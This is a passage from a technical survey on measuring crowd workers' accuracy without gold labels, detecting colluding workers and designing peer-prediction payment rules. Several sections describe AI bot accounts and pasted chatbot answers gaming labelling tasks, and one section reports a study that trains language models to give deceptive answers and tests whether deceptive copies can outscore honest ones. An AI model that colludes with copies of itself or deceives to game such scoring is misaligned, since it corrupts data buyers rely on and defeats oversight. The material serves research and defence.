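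The clearest cases of deliberate coordination come from settings where people care about the result. Jagabathula and colleagues mention groups of fake reviewers who targeted products on Amazon, and users who raised the popularity of advertisements and phishing articles on Digg, a link-sharing site. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) reports on what researchers call the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. Such campaigns are less of a threat to a buyer of bird labels than to a site that publishes ratings.

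Automated accounts make coordination easier. One operator can run many accounts, and if they all use the same language model, they will give mostly the same labels without further planning. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) notes that running bots on paid survey platforms can be profitable when the computing costs less than the payout, and it cites studies in which most responses may have come from bots. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (2026), AI agents pass ordinary attention checks as easily as typical participants do.

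Such accounts can also outrank honest workers in smaller numbers than the colluders in the table, because a model's answers are usually better than chance. Suppose the accounts all give the same answers, which are right 70% of the time, while honest workers are right 80% of the time. Each account then has a correlation of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with an honest worker instead of 0, and the share needed to outrank honest workers falls from 26% to 14%. If the model is as accurate as the honest workers, its accounts outrank them no matter how few there are.

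The tests described earlier flagged far more suspected AI agents on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI-agent runs passed a video check. Xu and Malkin found many pasted chatbot answers on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, but saw no participants using agents that operate a web browser.

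*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the best evidence that the problem is rare. The study matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on a high-quality research platform. Only 1% of 712,930 submissions involved help from AI, and the rate did not detectably increase over more than three years. The study observed AI use directly, whereas most other figures depend on detection software or on what workers admit. However, these workers had agreed to share their chat histories, which someone running a set of automated accounts would be unlikely to do.

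Guntuku also found that 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, a category that includes yes/no labels. The platform's detector does not cover these responses because it was designed for open-ended text. The platform's customers paid for assisted work almost every time, even when the instructions prohibited AI.

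When colluders are rare, the harm they do depends on the method. If 1% of a large crowd colludes and honest workers are right 80% of the time, the shortcut estimates the honest workers' accuracy at 80% and the colluders' at 51%, so the damage is negligible. But two or three colluders are enough to ruin Triangular Estimation. A small job may also attract a much higher share of colluders than the platform average.

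### Finding the workers whose errors are independent

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the workers to behave in any way, including colluding perfectly. They keep the covariance term in the agreement equation, which leaves more unknowns than equations. To compensate, they assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers follow the one-coin model and are better than chance. In a crowd of ten, that means at least seven honest workers, though the buyer doesn't need to know which workers they are.

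The algorithm tries many trios of workers. For each trio, it assumes that all three are honest and calculates their accuracies from their agreement rates. It then calculates every other worker's accuracy from their agreement with the trio. Any agreement that these accuracies can't explain must be covariance. If the trio is honest, at least n/2 + 2 workers will have almost no covariance with any other worker.

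Take seven honest workers with an accuracy of 80% and three colluders whose shared answers are unrelated to the truth. Starting from three honest workers and starting from the three colluders give these explanations:

| Trio supposed honest | Accuracy of the seven | Accuracy of the three | Workers with no shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the seven | 80% | 50% | 7 |
| The three colluders | 50% | 100% | 3 |

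Both explanations reproduce every agreement rate exactly. In the second, the colluders agree because they are always right, and the seven honest workers are guessers who happen to share many mistakes. The assumption rules out the second explanation because it requires seven workers with independent errors, and only three workers have them in that explanation.

A large crowd has too many trios for the algorithm to try them all, but it can try a random sample. Because more than half of the workers are honest, a random trio has at least a one in eight chance of being entirely honest, and 35 random trios have a 99% chance of including one that is.

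Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that at most one solution satisfies their assumption, and that two different solutions can fit if only half of the workers are honest, even when everyone is better than chance. Their guarantee for finite data is weak because the bound on the error in the estimated accuracies shrinks with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. Halving the bound therefore takes about 256 times as many items. The method may do better in practice than this worst case. In their tests on synthetic and real data, it clearly outperformed existing methods when adversaries were present.

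Song and colleagues look for collusion one pair at a time. They suppose that two workers collude on some unknown share of items, H, and always match on those. On the rest they match as often as their accuracies predict. If two workers who are each right 80% of the time match on 84% of items instead of the expected 68%, then

H = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5

so they appear to collude on half of the items. The full method estimates accuracies and collusion together, and it adds a penalty that sets H to zero for most pairs unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. It can therefore handle workers who collude only now and then to avoid detection, or who have different accomplices on different items. The extra agreement could also come from hard items, which is why the authors explain how to build item difficulty into the model.

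### Discarding extreme estimates

Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee requires most pairs of workers to have items in common. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, study crowds in which many pairs have none. They use a table of correlations between pairs of workers, in which the entry for two honest workers is the product of their reliabilities. An adversary can corrupt a whole row and column of the table but can't affect the correlations between honest workers.

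The algorithm starts with a guess at every worker's reliability and improves it in rounds. To update worker i, it divides i's correlation with each partner by that partner's current estimated reliability, which produces one estimate of i's reliability per partner. It then discards up to F of the highest estimates and up to F of the lowest, and averages the rest. The buyer chooses F as a limit on how many adversaries any worker shares items with.

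Suppose three of twenty workers collude and the others are right 80% of the time. Once the estimates are close to the truth, each of an honest worker's 16 honest partners gives a reliability estimate of 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 for that worker, and the three colluders give 0. With F set to 3, the algorithm drops the three zeros and keeps the correct value. For a colluder, all 17 honest partners give 0 and the other two colluders give high values. The algorithm drops those high values, so the colluder ends up with a reliability of 0.

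Ma and Olshevsky prove that this works exactly when, for any two groups of workers with no members in common, at least one group contains a worker who shares items with at least 2F + 1 workers outside that group. Otherwise, a group could be so isolated that adversaries control most of what the algorithm learns about it. They calculate that if the buyer assigns pairs of workers to items at random, the method can tolerate about 16% adversaries in a crowd of ten billion, and a larger share in smaller crowds.

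They tested the method on 17 public datasets, after replacing randomly chosen workers with simulated adversaries. It predicted the true labels better than twelve other methods on 16 of the datasets, and on some of the largest it still worked with about half of the workers corrupted. The exception was a dataset on which the ordinary workers were unreliable. Without the added adversaries, other methods did better on some datasets, so choosing this method can mean less accurate labels when nobody is cheating. In their simulations, the most damaging adversaries were wrong more often than right, copied one another, and shared items with many other workers.

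*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies how to combine experts' reports on a single question when some of the experts are adversaries. If there are at most k adversaries and their share is small enough, dropping the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest gives the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the expected extra absolute error compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. With more general kinds of reports and relationships between experts, however, a small group of adversaries could still do serious damage.

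Jagabathula and colleagues remove suspicious workers before estimating anything. For each item with conflicting labels, the simpler of their two algorithms gives each side one unit of penalty, split equally among the workers on that side. If four workers say "yes" and one says "no", each "yes" worker gets a penalty of 0.25 and the "no" worker gets a penalty of 1. Workers with the highest average penalties are probably adversaries, provided that honest workers are in the majority. A coordinated group can defeat this algorithm by outnumbering honest workers on selected items. The second algorithm limits the damage such a group can do by assigning each side's whole penalty to one worker, chosen so that penalties are spread as evenly as possible.

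Both algorithms were tested on five real datasets with no added adversaries. Removing up to ten workers improved the accuracy of the final labels by 9.8% on average across six ways of combining votes. The datasets had between 66 and 386 workers, so a small number of unusual workers evidently caused much of the error. The test can't show whether those workers were dishonest or merely bad at the task.

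### When the honest workers may be a minority

The defences so far assume that most workers are honest. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) can instead rely on a single worker whom the buyer trusts. It also allows honest workers to be more accurate on some classes than on others, as in Dawid and Skene's model.

Their method uses the pattern of each worker's agreement rates with everyone else. For yes/no questions, honest workers' patterns are all mixtures of the same four basic patterns, one for each combination of true label and answer (with k labels, there are k²). Colluders agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the true label, so their patterns don't fit. The program tries to rebuild each worker's pattern from the others' patterns, then sorts the workers into two groups, putting together those who are useful for rebuilding one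 another. The buyer treats the larger group as honest or, if there is a trusted worker, the group that includes that worker. The method then reduces the other group's labels to one combined vote per item, so that its members can't outvote the honest group.

The method needs more than k² honest workers, or at least five for yes/no questions and 26 for questions with five labels. It also assumes that adversaries don't see the honest workers' answers. Traganitis and Giannakis tested it on six real datasets with simulated adversaries. When the adversaries gave the same wrong answer to 90% of the items and the correct answer to the rest, the version with a trusted worker had the most accurate final labels over the whole range of adversaries. Detection was harder in simulations where the adversaries behaved like honest workers on most items. When they corrupted only a small share, the program put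 everybody in one group and missed the adversaries. Traganitis and Giannakis leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, provide such a guarantee without assuming an honest majority or a trusted worker, but the buyer has to rate some items personally. In their setting, workers rate items so that the buyer can find the best ones. At least a share α of the workers is reliable, meaning that they err independently and roughly agree with the buyer about which items are better. The rest may collude and may know how the reliable workers behave.

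Reliable workers rank the items in similar ways, so they form a large group. If a fraction α of the workers are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. When a quarter are reliable, for example, the buyer has at most four candidate groups and can compare each group's ratings with their own on a few random items. Two workers may have rated none of the same items, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a small number of shared preference patterns. It also gives every worker the same number of top choices, because a spammer who rated half of the items as excellent would otherwise have more influence than an honest worker who praised only a tenth.

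The number of ratings needed from each person doesn't depend on the size of the crowd, if the number of items grows no faster than the number of workers. Halving the share of reliable workers multiplies the bound on each worker's ratings by eight, but hardly changes the number the buyer must supply. Halving the acceptable loss of quality multiplies the bound on each worker's ratings by 16 and the bound on the buyer's by about four. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in these bounds, so a buyer can't use them to work out how many ratings to plan for.

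The buyer's own ratings are necessary because a dishonest group can copy everything about the honest one except its accuracy. Steinhardt and colleagues describe adversaries who behave exactly like the reliable workers, but with the items shuffled. The two groups are equally large and consistent, so the workers' ratings alone can't show which is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that, in some jobs with yes/no labels, k adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest workers, even if the honest workers are never wrong. In the simplest case, there is one of each, and the adversary always gives the opposite answer.

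In the crowd of ten, if both answers are equally common, the two explanations in the earlier table give every possible set of labels the same probability, not just the same agreement rates. More items or a more sophisticated analysis of the labels therefore could not distinguish them. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method chooses the first explanation because it assumes that most workers err independently. If the three "colluders" were experts and the seven "honest" workers had all learned from the same bad guidebook, the method would choose the wrong group. No method that uses only agreement can tell whether a large, consistent group is right or wrong.

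A few gold labels can show which group of workers is honest. Suppose five workers are honest and right 80% of the time, and the other five collude. The agreement rates clearly separate the two groups, and their majority answers differ on half of the items. On those items, the honest group's majority answer is right 94% of the time. If the buyer finds the correct answers to five of these items, there is a 99.8% chance that at least three will match the honest group's answers. Steinhardt and colleagues have the buyer rate items only after all the workers have finished, so that the adversaries can't adapt their answers to the buyer's ratings.

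## What changes when workers are paid by how often they agree?

So far, each worker's accuracy has been a fixed number that the buyer tries to estimate. Paying workers for agreeing can change that accuracy, because a bonus may persuade them to try harder. But it also gives them a reason to look for easier ways to agree, and then the agreement rate no longer measures accuracy. Peer prediction is the study of payment rules that reward workers by comparing their reports with those of their peers, and much of it concerns how to encourage effort without encouraging these shortcuts.

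### Why paying for every match fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a worker whenever their label matches that of a reference worker. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) explains that honest reporting can be an equilibrium under this rule, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to act differently. But workers can also collect the maximum payment without looking at the photographs, by agreeing to give the same answer every time. The matching equation then yields a perfect accuracy estimate for each of them.

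Even workers who do look at the photographs may have a reason to lie if one answer is rare. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time and 5% of the photographs show a bunting. Most of the photographs that a worker thinks show a bunting will then not show one. A worker who thinks they see a bunting can therefore expect a peer to say "yes" with probability only 0.30, so answering "no" is more likely to earn the payment.

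### Subtracting the matches expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. For each photograph that worker i labels, the buyer picks a reference worker j who has labelled it too. The buyer also takes a number of other photographs labelled by each of them, with none in common, and works out their shares of "yes" answers, yᵢ and yⱼ. The score for the shared photograph is

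score = (1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch) − [yᵢyⱼ + (1 − yᵢ)(1 − yⱼ)]

The term in square brackets is how often the two would match if each answered at random but said "yes" as often as usual. If worker i said "yes" to three of ten other photographs and worker j to two of ten, the term is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. A match then earns 0.38 points and a mismatch loses 0.62. The buyer chooses how much money a point is worth, and can add a constant to every score so no payment is negative.

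If everybody always answers "yes", every pair matches, but the expected match rate is also 1, so everybody earns zero. Workers who flip coins earn zero on average too, even if the coins are biased.

Honest workers with independent errors earn an average of 2θᵢθⱼπ(1 − π) points per label, where π is the share of photographs that show a bunting. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's version, for equally accurate workers, omits the factor of 2.) This average is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement. Workers who are right 80% of the time earn 0.18 points when half of the photographs show buntings, but only 0.034 when 5% do. The score therefore doesn't estimate accuracy by itself, but workers who face similar peers and photographs earn average scores proportional to their reliabilities.

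The subtraction also removes the reason to hide a rare sighting. In the example with 5% buntings, a worker who thinks they see one and says "yes" loses 0.39 points in expected matches. But the answer also raises their share of "yes" answers, which the buyer uses to score their other labels. Since peers mostly say "no", a higher share lowers the chance match rate subtracted from those scores, and the worker gains 0.54 points. Answering honestly therefore gains them 0.15 points overall. This works only if the buyer uses each answer equally often in the chance terms of the worker's other labels.

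In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a worker who makes no effort is right half the time, and effort raises accuracy to the worker's personal maximum. They prove that if points are worth enough to make the effort worthwhile, working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium. No other equilibrium pays more, as long as workers can't tell their tasks apart before doing them.

The equilibrium in which everyone guesses remains. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that peer-prediction rules always have an uninformative equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted workers can eliminate this one. If there is any chance that the reference worker always works honestly, effort earns more than guessing, and the buyer doesn't need to know who the trusted workers are. But if everyone else guesses and there is only a 1% chance that the reference worker is trusted,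 then to make effort worthwhile, each point must be worth a hundred times as much as it would be if all the peers were honest and equally good.

### Agreeing on a pattern

Subtracting chance agreement does not stop workers from coordinating on something that varies between tasks. Liu and Chen give an example in which workers say "no" to odd-numbered tasks and "yes" to even-numbered ones. They always match, and because each says "yes" half the time, their chance agreement is 0.5, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per label. That is nearly three times what honest workers with 80% accuracy would earn.

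Colluders can earn more than 0.5, which Liu and Chen call the highest possible score. In one assignment that Liu and Chen suggest, worker 1 labels tasks 1 and 2, worker 2 labels tasks 1 and 3, worker 3 labels tasks 2 and 4, and worker 4 labels tasks 3 and 4. Workers 1 and 2 both say "no" to task 1. The buyer compares worker 1's "yes" to task 2 with worker 2's "no" to task 3 and concludes that the two would never match by chance. They earn a full point, and so does every other pair.

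The remedy is to assign tasks at random and shuffle the numbering of tasks and workers, so that a task with an odd number for one worker may have an even number for another. This doesn't help if workers coordinate on something visible in the task, such as whether the bird faces left or right. Zhang and colleagues call such information a "cheap signal", and a chatbot's answer is another example. If two workers paste in answers from the same chatbot, which says "yes" half the time, they too earn 0.5 points per label.

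### Testing one bonus after another

Dasgupta and Ghosh leave the buyer to work out how much to pay per point, whereas Liu and Chen's mechanism learns this from the labels. Workers receive a fixed payment for each task plus their Dasgupta–Ghosh score multiplied by B, the bonus per point. As before, the cost of high effort varies at random from task to task, and only the worker knows it. Low effort costs nothing.

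The best policy for a worker is to make an effort whenever the cost is below some threshold. Take again the workers who are right 90% of the time with effort and 65% without it. Suppose that half of the photographs show buntings and that the cost of effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cents. If average accuracy is 80% and a point is worth 40 cents, a worker who tries earns 0.24 points on average and one who doesn't earns 0.09. Trying is then worth 6 cents, so workers try on the 60% of tasks that cost less than that, which is just what brings average accuracy to 80%. The same calculation for three bonus levels gives these results:

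| Value of a point | Tasks done with effort | Agreement rate | Accuracy | Majority of three is right | Bonuses per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 20% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 78% | 5 cents |
| 40 cents | 60% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 90% | 22 cents |
| 50 cents | 100% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 97% | 48 cents |

If a correct final label is worth $2 to the buyer, the middle bonus is the best of the three. It yields about $1.58 per photograph after bonuses, compared with $1.52 and $1.46 for the others. The buyer can't calculate these values in advance because the costs and accuracies are unknown. But the matching equation gives the accuracy at each bonus level, which is all the buyer needs to calculate them.

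The mechanism treats the choice of bonus level as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. In a testing round, the buyer offers one bonus level to two workers, gives them one shared task and some separate ones, and records whether their answers to the shared task match. Once every level has had enough tests, the buyer offers everyone the level that looks best. The required number of tests grows, so the buyer returns to testing from time to time.

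Liu and Chen measure performance by regret, the total value the buyer loses over T rounds by not offering the best bonus from the start. They prove that regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The buyer loses value because testing uses up rounds on poor bonuses, too little testing leaves the accuracies uncertain, and the best bonus may lie between two of the levels tested. Testing about T^(1/4) levels, each about √T × log T times, balances these three losses.

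Average regret per round therefore shrinks slowly towards zero, and halving the bound on it takes about 16 times as many rounds. In a job of 10,000 rounds, a buyer who follows the formulas literally has ten bonus levels and spends about 9,200 rounds on testing. With a million rounds, testing still takes up 44%.

The bound also contains a factor that grows as low-effort accuracy, p_L, approaches one half, where the matching equation is most sensitive to error. Liu and Chen give this factor as 1/√(2p_L − 1), but their proof wrongly assumes that the agreement rate is never below p_L. For example, workers who are right 55% of the time agree on only 50.5% of items. The factor should be 1/(2p_L − 1), which is 10 instead of 3.2 when p_L is 0.55. This correction does not change the T^(3/4) rate.

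### Preventing workers from raising their own pay

Workers who expect to return have a reason to mislead the buyer. If they put in less effort when the bonus is low, their agreement rate falls, and the buyer may wrongly conclude that good labels require a higher bonus. The accuracy estimate would still be correct, since the labels are worse.

Liu and Chen prevent this by dividing the workers at random into two groups. The buyer sets each group's bonus using only the other group's labels, and picks each worker's reference worker from the same group as that worker. A worker who slacks off can therefore change only the other group's bonuses, and loses some of today's bonus by doing so.

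Liu and Chen also consider a pact in which everybody holds back effort until the bonus is a fixed amount higher than it needs to be. They prove that this pact is not an equilibrium. In the example, when a point is worth 40 cents, making an effort is worth 3 cents to a worker even if nobody else does, so anyone whose effort costs them less than 3 cents would gain by breaking the pact. They argue that similar reasoning rules out every pact in which all workers hold back effort in the same way.

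The result shows that such a pact would not be self-enforcing, but it doesn't rule one out, since workers might keep to it out of loyalty. A person with accounts in both groups could also use each account to raise the other's bonus. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every account belongs to a different person.

### Several equilibria, and one that the data can't reveal

Liu and Chen prove that if low-effort accuracy is above one half and the distribution of costs has a suitable shape, exactly one positive cost threshold gives an equilibrium in which workers try if their cost is below the threshold and report honestly. They also list other equilibria. The table shows what the buyer would observe in each case, using the 40-cent bonus from the example.

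| What all workers do | Agreement rate | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try when the cost is below 6 cents, report honestly | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Try when the cost is below 6 cents, report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Say "yes" at random 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

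In the last two rows, the matching equation assigns high accuracy to workers who know nothing. The payment rule helps detect this, because a high agreement rate with an average score of zero shows that the workers are matching only by chance. If low effort amounts to guessing, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody tries, because effort can't improve a worker's chance of matching a coin-flipper.

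In the second row, every worker inverts their labels. This leaves both the agreement rate and the payments unchanged, so workers have no financial reason to prefer honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this equilibrium unnatural, risky and unlikely to arise in practice. Inverting also pays less if some workers are always honest. If a tenth of the crowd is, an inverter's average score falls from 0.18 to 0.144. Liu and Chen's surrogate scores avoid the inversion problem, but the buyer needs to know which answer is more often true.

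Besides the assumptions behind the matching equation, the sequential mechanism's guarantees require all workers to be equally accurate at a given level of effort and to have costs drawn from the same distribution. The buyer must also know a lower bound, itself above one half, on workers' accuracy without effort. Errors must be independent at every bonus level, which may be hardest to satisfy when the bonus is low. If workers use the same chatbot to save effort when the bonus is low, they will agree more than they do at high bonuses, and the buyer will conclude that paying less gives better labels.

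### Do people behave as the theory predicts?

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. In each round of a repeated game, Mechanical Turk workers privately received one of two signals, reported one of the two, and were paid based on how their reports compared with other players' reports. The study used an older payment rule that doesn't subtract chance agreement as Dasgupta and Ghosh's does, so some dishonest equilibria paid more than honesty. Players quickly began to coordinate on these dishonest equilibria, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review of the field. A control group that received a fixed payment was more truthful.

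Labelling jobs differ from this game in important ways. The players received their signals without effort, so those on fixed pay could report honestly without doing any work. According to the review, fixed pay may do worse when finding the answer takes effort. Players also saw their possible earnings and had many rounds to learn to coordinate. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that the researchers told players only the payoffs, whereas a real buyer would encourage honesty.

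Other experiments have used the Bayesian truth serum, a method that asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. In most of them, researchers simply told participants that honest answers would earn the most. The review calls this the "intimidation method" and concludes that it makes reports more accurate. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, for example, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying them for each name they claimed to know made them claim more invented names, but this bias almost disappeared when researchers also told them that honesty would maximise their score. Such results show that people respond to the promise, which would work even if the formula did not reward honesty. In one of the experiments, participants saw their running scores but received no such promise, and they also claimed fewer invented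 names as the survey went on. This is better evidence for the scoring rule itself.

There is less evidence on rules that subtract chance agreement. Radanovic and Faltings, who extended Dasgupta and Ghosh's idea to most kinds of crowd work, report that their experiments validated the theory. According to the review, a 2020 trial that paid Mechanical Turk forecasters partly by such a rule is unconvincing because the average error in every group was larger than random guessing would produce.

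A rule can also encourage honesty on average and still pay individuals unfairly. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, define measurement integrity as how well payments reflect the quality of people's actual reports. In simulations and tests on real data, they found that some rules can reward people fairly in certain circumstances. This is difficult because luck can outweigh a difference in accuracy, as it can under the Dasgupta–Ghosh score. Suppose that two workers with accuracies of 80% and 70% each label 100 photographs, half of which show buntings, and that their peers are right 80% of the time. On average the better worker earns 18 points and the weaker one 12, but the weaker one will score higher by luck almost one time in five.

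### Peer prediction with language models

Workers who copy from a chatbot help test which score best separates careful workers from careless ones. Zhang and colleagues took real labels for offensive comments and for comparisons of chatbot answers, then replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Corrected agreement" extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to more than two answers. The last column is Zhang and colleagues' own score, described earlier, which applies that correction within each group of items to which the buyer's language model gives the same label.

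| Labels | Plain agreement | Corrected agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Corrected within model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Plain agreement did worst on every set. On three of the four sets, at least a tenth of the runs scored 0.45 or lower, meaning cheats tended to outrank real workers. The correction for chance accounted for most of the improvement for offensive comments, while conditioning on the model's labels mattered most for preferred answers. When all the cheats answered at random or favoured the common label, older methods such as Dawid and Skene's often did better. The comparison also counts every original worker as careful, although some may have cheated.

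Peer prediction can also score language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), several models answer the same question, and their answers are too long for exact matches to be useful. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. A good answer should help the expert predict what other models will write, even if the expert couldn't have answered the question itself.

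Qiu and colleagues compared the scores with known answers on about 37,000 questions. Across subjects, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.66 in science and mathematics but 0.33 elsewhere, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. For single answers, the correlation between score and correctness was at best 0.19, and it was −0.16 with the largest expert. They attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome. That can explain only part of the gap, because a score with a bell-shaped distribution that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8. The scores can help to rank models, but no equivalent of the matching equation converts them into a percentage of correct answers.

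The method did better at detecting deliberate deception, especially when the expert was much smaller than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In another test, they instructed one, two or three of four copies of a model to deceive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

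## How precise are the estimates, and how do they do on real labels?

A buyer can only estimate the agreement rate q from the share of matches in a sample. If the buyer compares N pairs of labels, each on a different item, that share typically differs from q by its standard error, √(q(1 − q)/N). This causes an error in the accuracy estimated from the matching equation, and the error is larger when the crowd is less accurate.

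### Why a weak crowd takes so many comparisons

The solution of the matching equation is p = 1/2 + √(2q − 1)/2. Its slope shows how far the estimate moves when the agreement rate is slightly off:

dp/dq = 1/(2√(2q − 1)) = 1/(2(2p − 1))

The last step uses the fact that √(2q − 1) equals 2p − 1. Multiplying the slope by the standard error of the agreement rate gives

standard error of p = √(q(1 − q)/N) / (2(2p − 1))

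For 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.012, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 percentage points either way. For an accuracy of 55%, the standard error is 0.079 and the interval extends 15 points either way. With 1,000 gold checks instead, the standard errors would be 0.013 at 80% accuracy and 0.016 at 55%. The table shows how many comparisons or gold checks bring the standard error down to one percentage point.

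| True accuracy | Comparisons of two labels | Gold checks of one label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 580 | 900 |
| 80% | 1,510 | 1,600 |
| 70% | 3,810 | 2,100 |
| 60% | 15,600 | 2,400 |
| 55% | 62,500 | 2,480 |
| 51% | 1,560,000 | 2,500 |

When workers are more than about 79% accurate, comparing two labels with each other gives a more precise estimate of accuracy than checking one label against gold. Checking both labels against gold would be more precise still. Collecting three labels per item gets more information from each label. The three pairs overlap, but at 80% accuracy they provide almost as much information as two separate comparisons, which would take four labels.

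The slope is so steep near one half that even the standard error is misleading. Workers who are right 55% of the time should match on 50.5% of items, but in more than a third of samples of 1,000 comparisons, the observed rate will be below 50% and the estimate will be reset to 50%. Workers who only guess will get an estimate of 50% about half the time, but in one sample in six their estimate will be 59% or higher. Their error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

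Liu and Chen understate this slope in their regret bound, as explained earlier. If workers are right 55% of the time without effort, reaching a given precision can take ten times as many tests as their printed constant implies.

### The precision of one worker's estimate

The three-worker formula combines three measured agreement rates, and their errors are related. If worker 1 has a lucky run and gets more items right than usual, the measured agreement with both partners will tend to be too high. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, work out these relationships. On n shared items, the covariance between worker j's agreement rates with workers i and k is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(2qᵢₖ − 1)/n. They combine the covariances with the slopes of the three-worker formula. For worker 1, small errors in the agreement rates change the estimate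 by about

(θ₁/2) × (error in q₁₂/C₁₂ + error in q₁₃/C₁₃ − error in q₂₃/C₂₃)

Applying this to the crew of four, with 1,000 items that everyone labels and the partners that Triangular Estimation would choose, gives the following standard errors in percentage points:

| Worker | True accuracy | Partners | From agreement | From 1,000 gold checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
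| 2 | 80% | 1 and 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 1 and 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 1 and 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Estimates from agreement are least precise for the best worker, because that worker has the weakest partners. Gold checks are most precise for that same worker, and agreement would need about seven times as many items to match their precision for worker 1. If the buyer compared worker 1 with workers 3 and 4 instead, the standard error would be 7.6 points. The agreement-based algorithm, which uses only each worker's average agreement rate, also has a standard error of 2.5 points for worker 1.

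Few real jobs have every worker label every item. If each worker labels a random half, two workers share only a quarter of the items, and the standard error doubles. Joglekar and colleagues found this pattern in simulations, where the width of their intervals was inversely proportional to the share of items each worker labelled. To compensate for having fewer shared items, they estimate a worker's error rate from several trios and give the more precise trios more weight. In a simulation with seven workers who labelled different numbers of items, the 50% confidence interval was 0.12 wide with equal weights and 0.05 wide with the best weights.

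### What makes a crowd hard to measure

Bonald and Combes prove a limit on how much any method can get out of the same labels. The limit depends on two numbers, A and B. A measures how informative the other workers are. For each worker, we find the pair of other workers whose reliabilities have the largest product, ignoring signs. A is the square root of the smallest of these products. In the crew of four, the smallest comes from worker 1's partners, so A is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. B is the sum of all the reliabilities, which is 2 for the crew.

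Suppose the buyer knows only that A is at least a and B is at least b. Each of n workers labels a share α of the items, and the buyer wants every estimated reliability to be within ε of the truth. Whatever method the buyer uses, there is some crowd for which it fails with probability δ or more unless the number of items exceeds both of these:

T₁ = c₁(1 − a)/(α²a⁴ε²) × ln(1/(4δ))

T₂ = c₂(1 − a)⁴(n − 4)/(α²a²b²) × ln(1/(4δ))

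Here c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. (The printed theorem says that the method fails for every such crowd. That can't be right, because a method that ignores the labels and always gives the same answer is perfect for the crowd that happens to fit it.)

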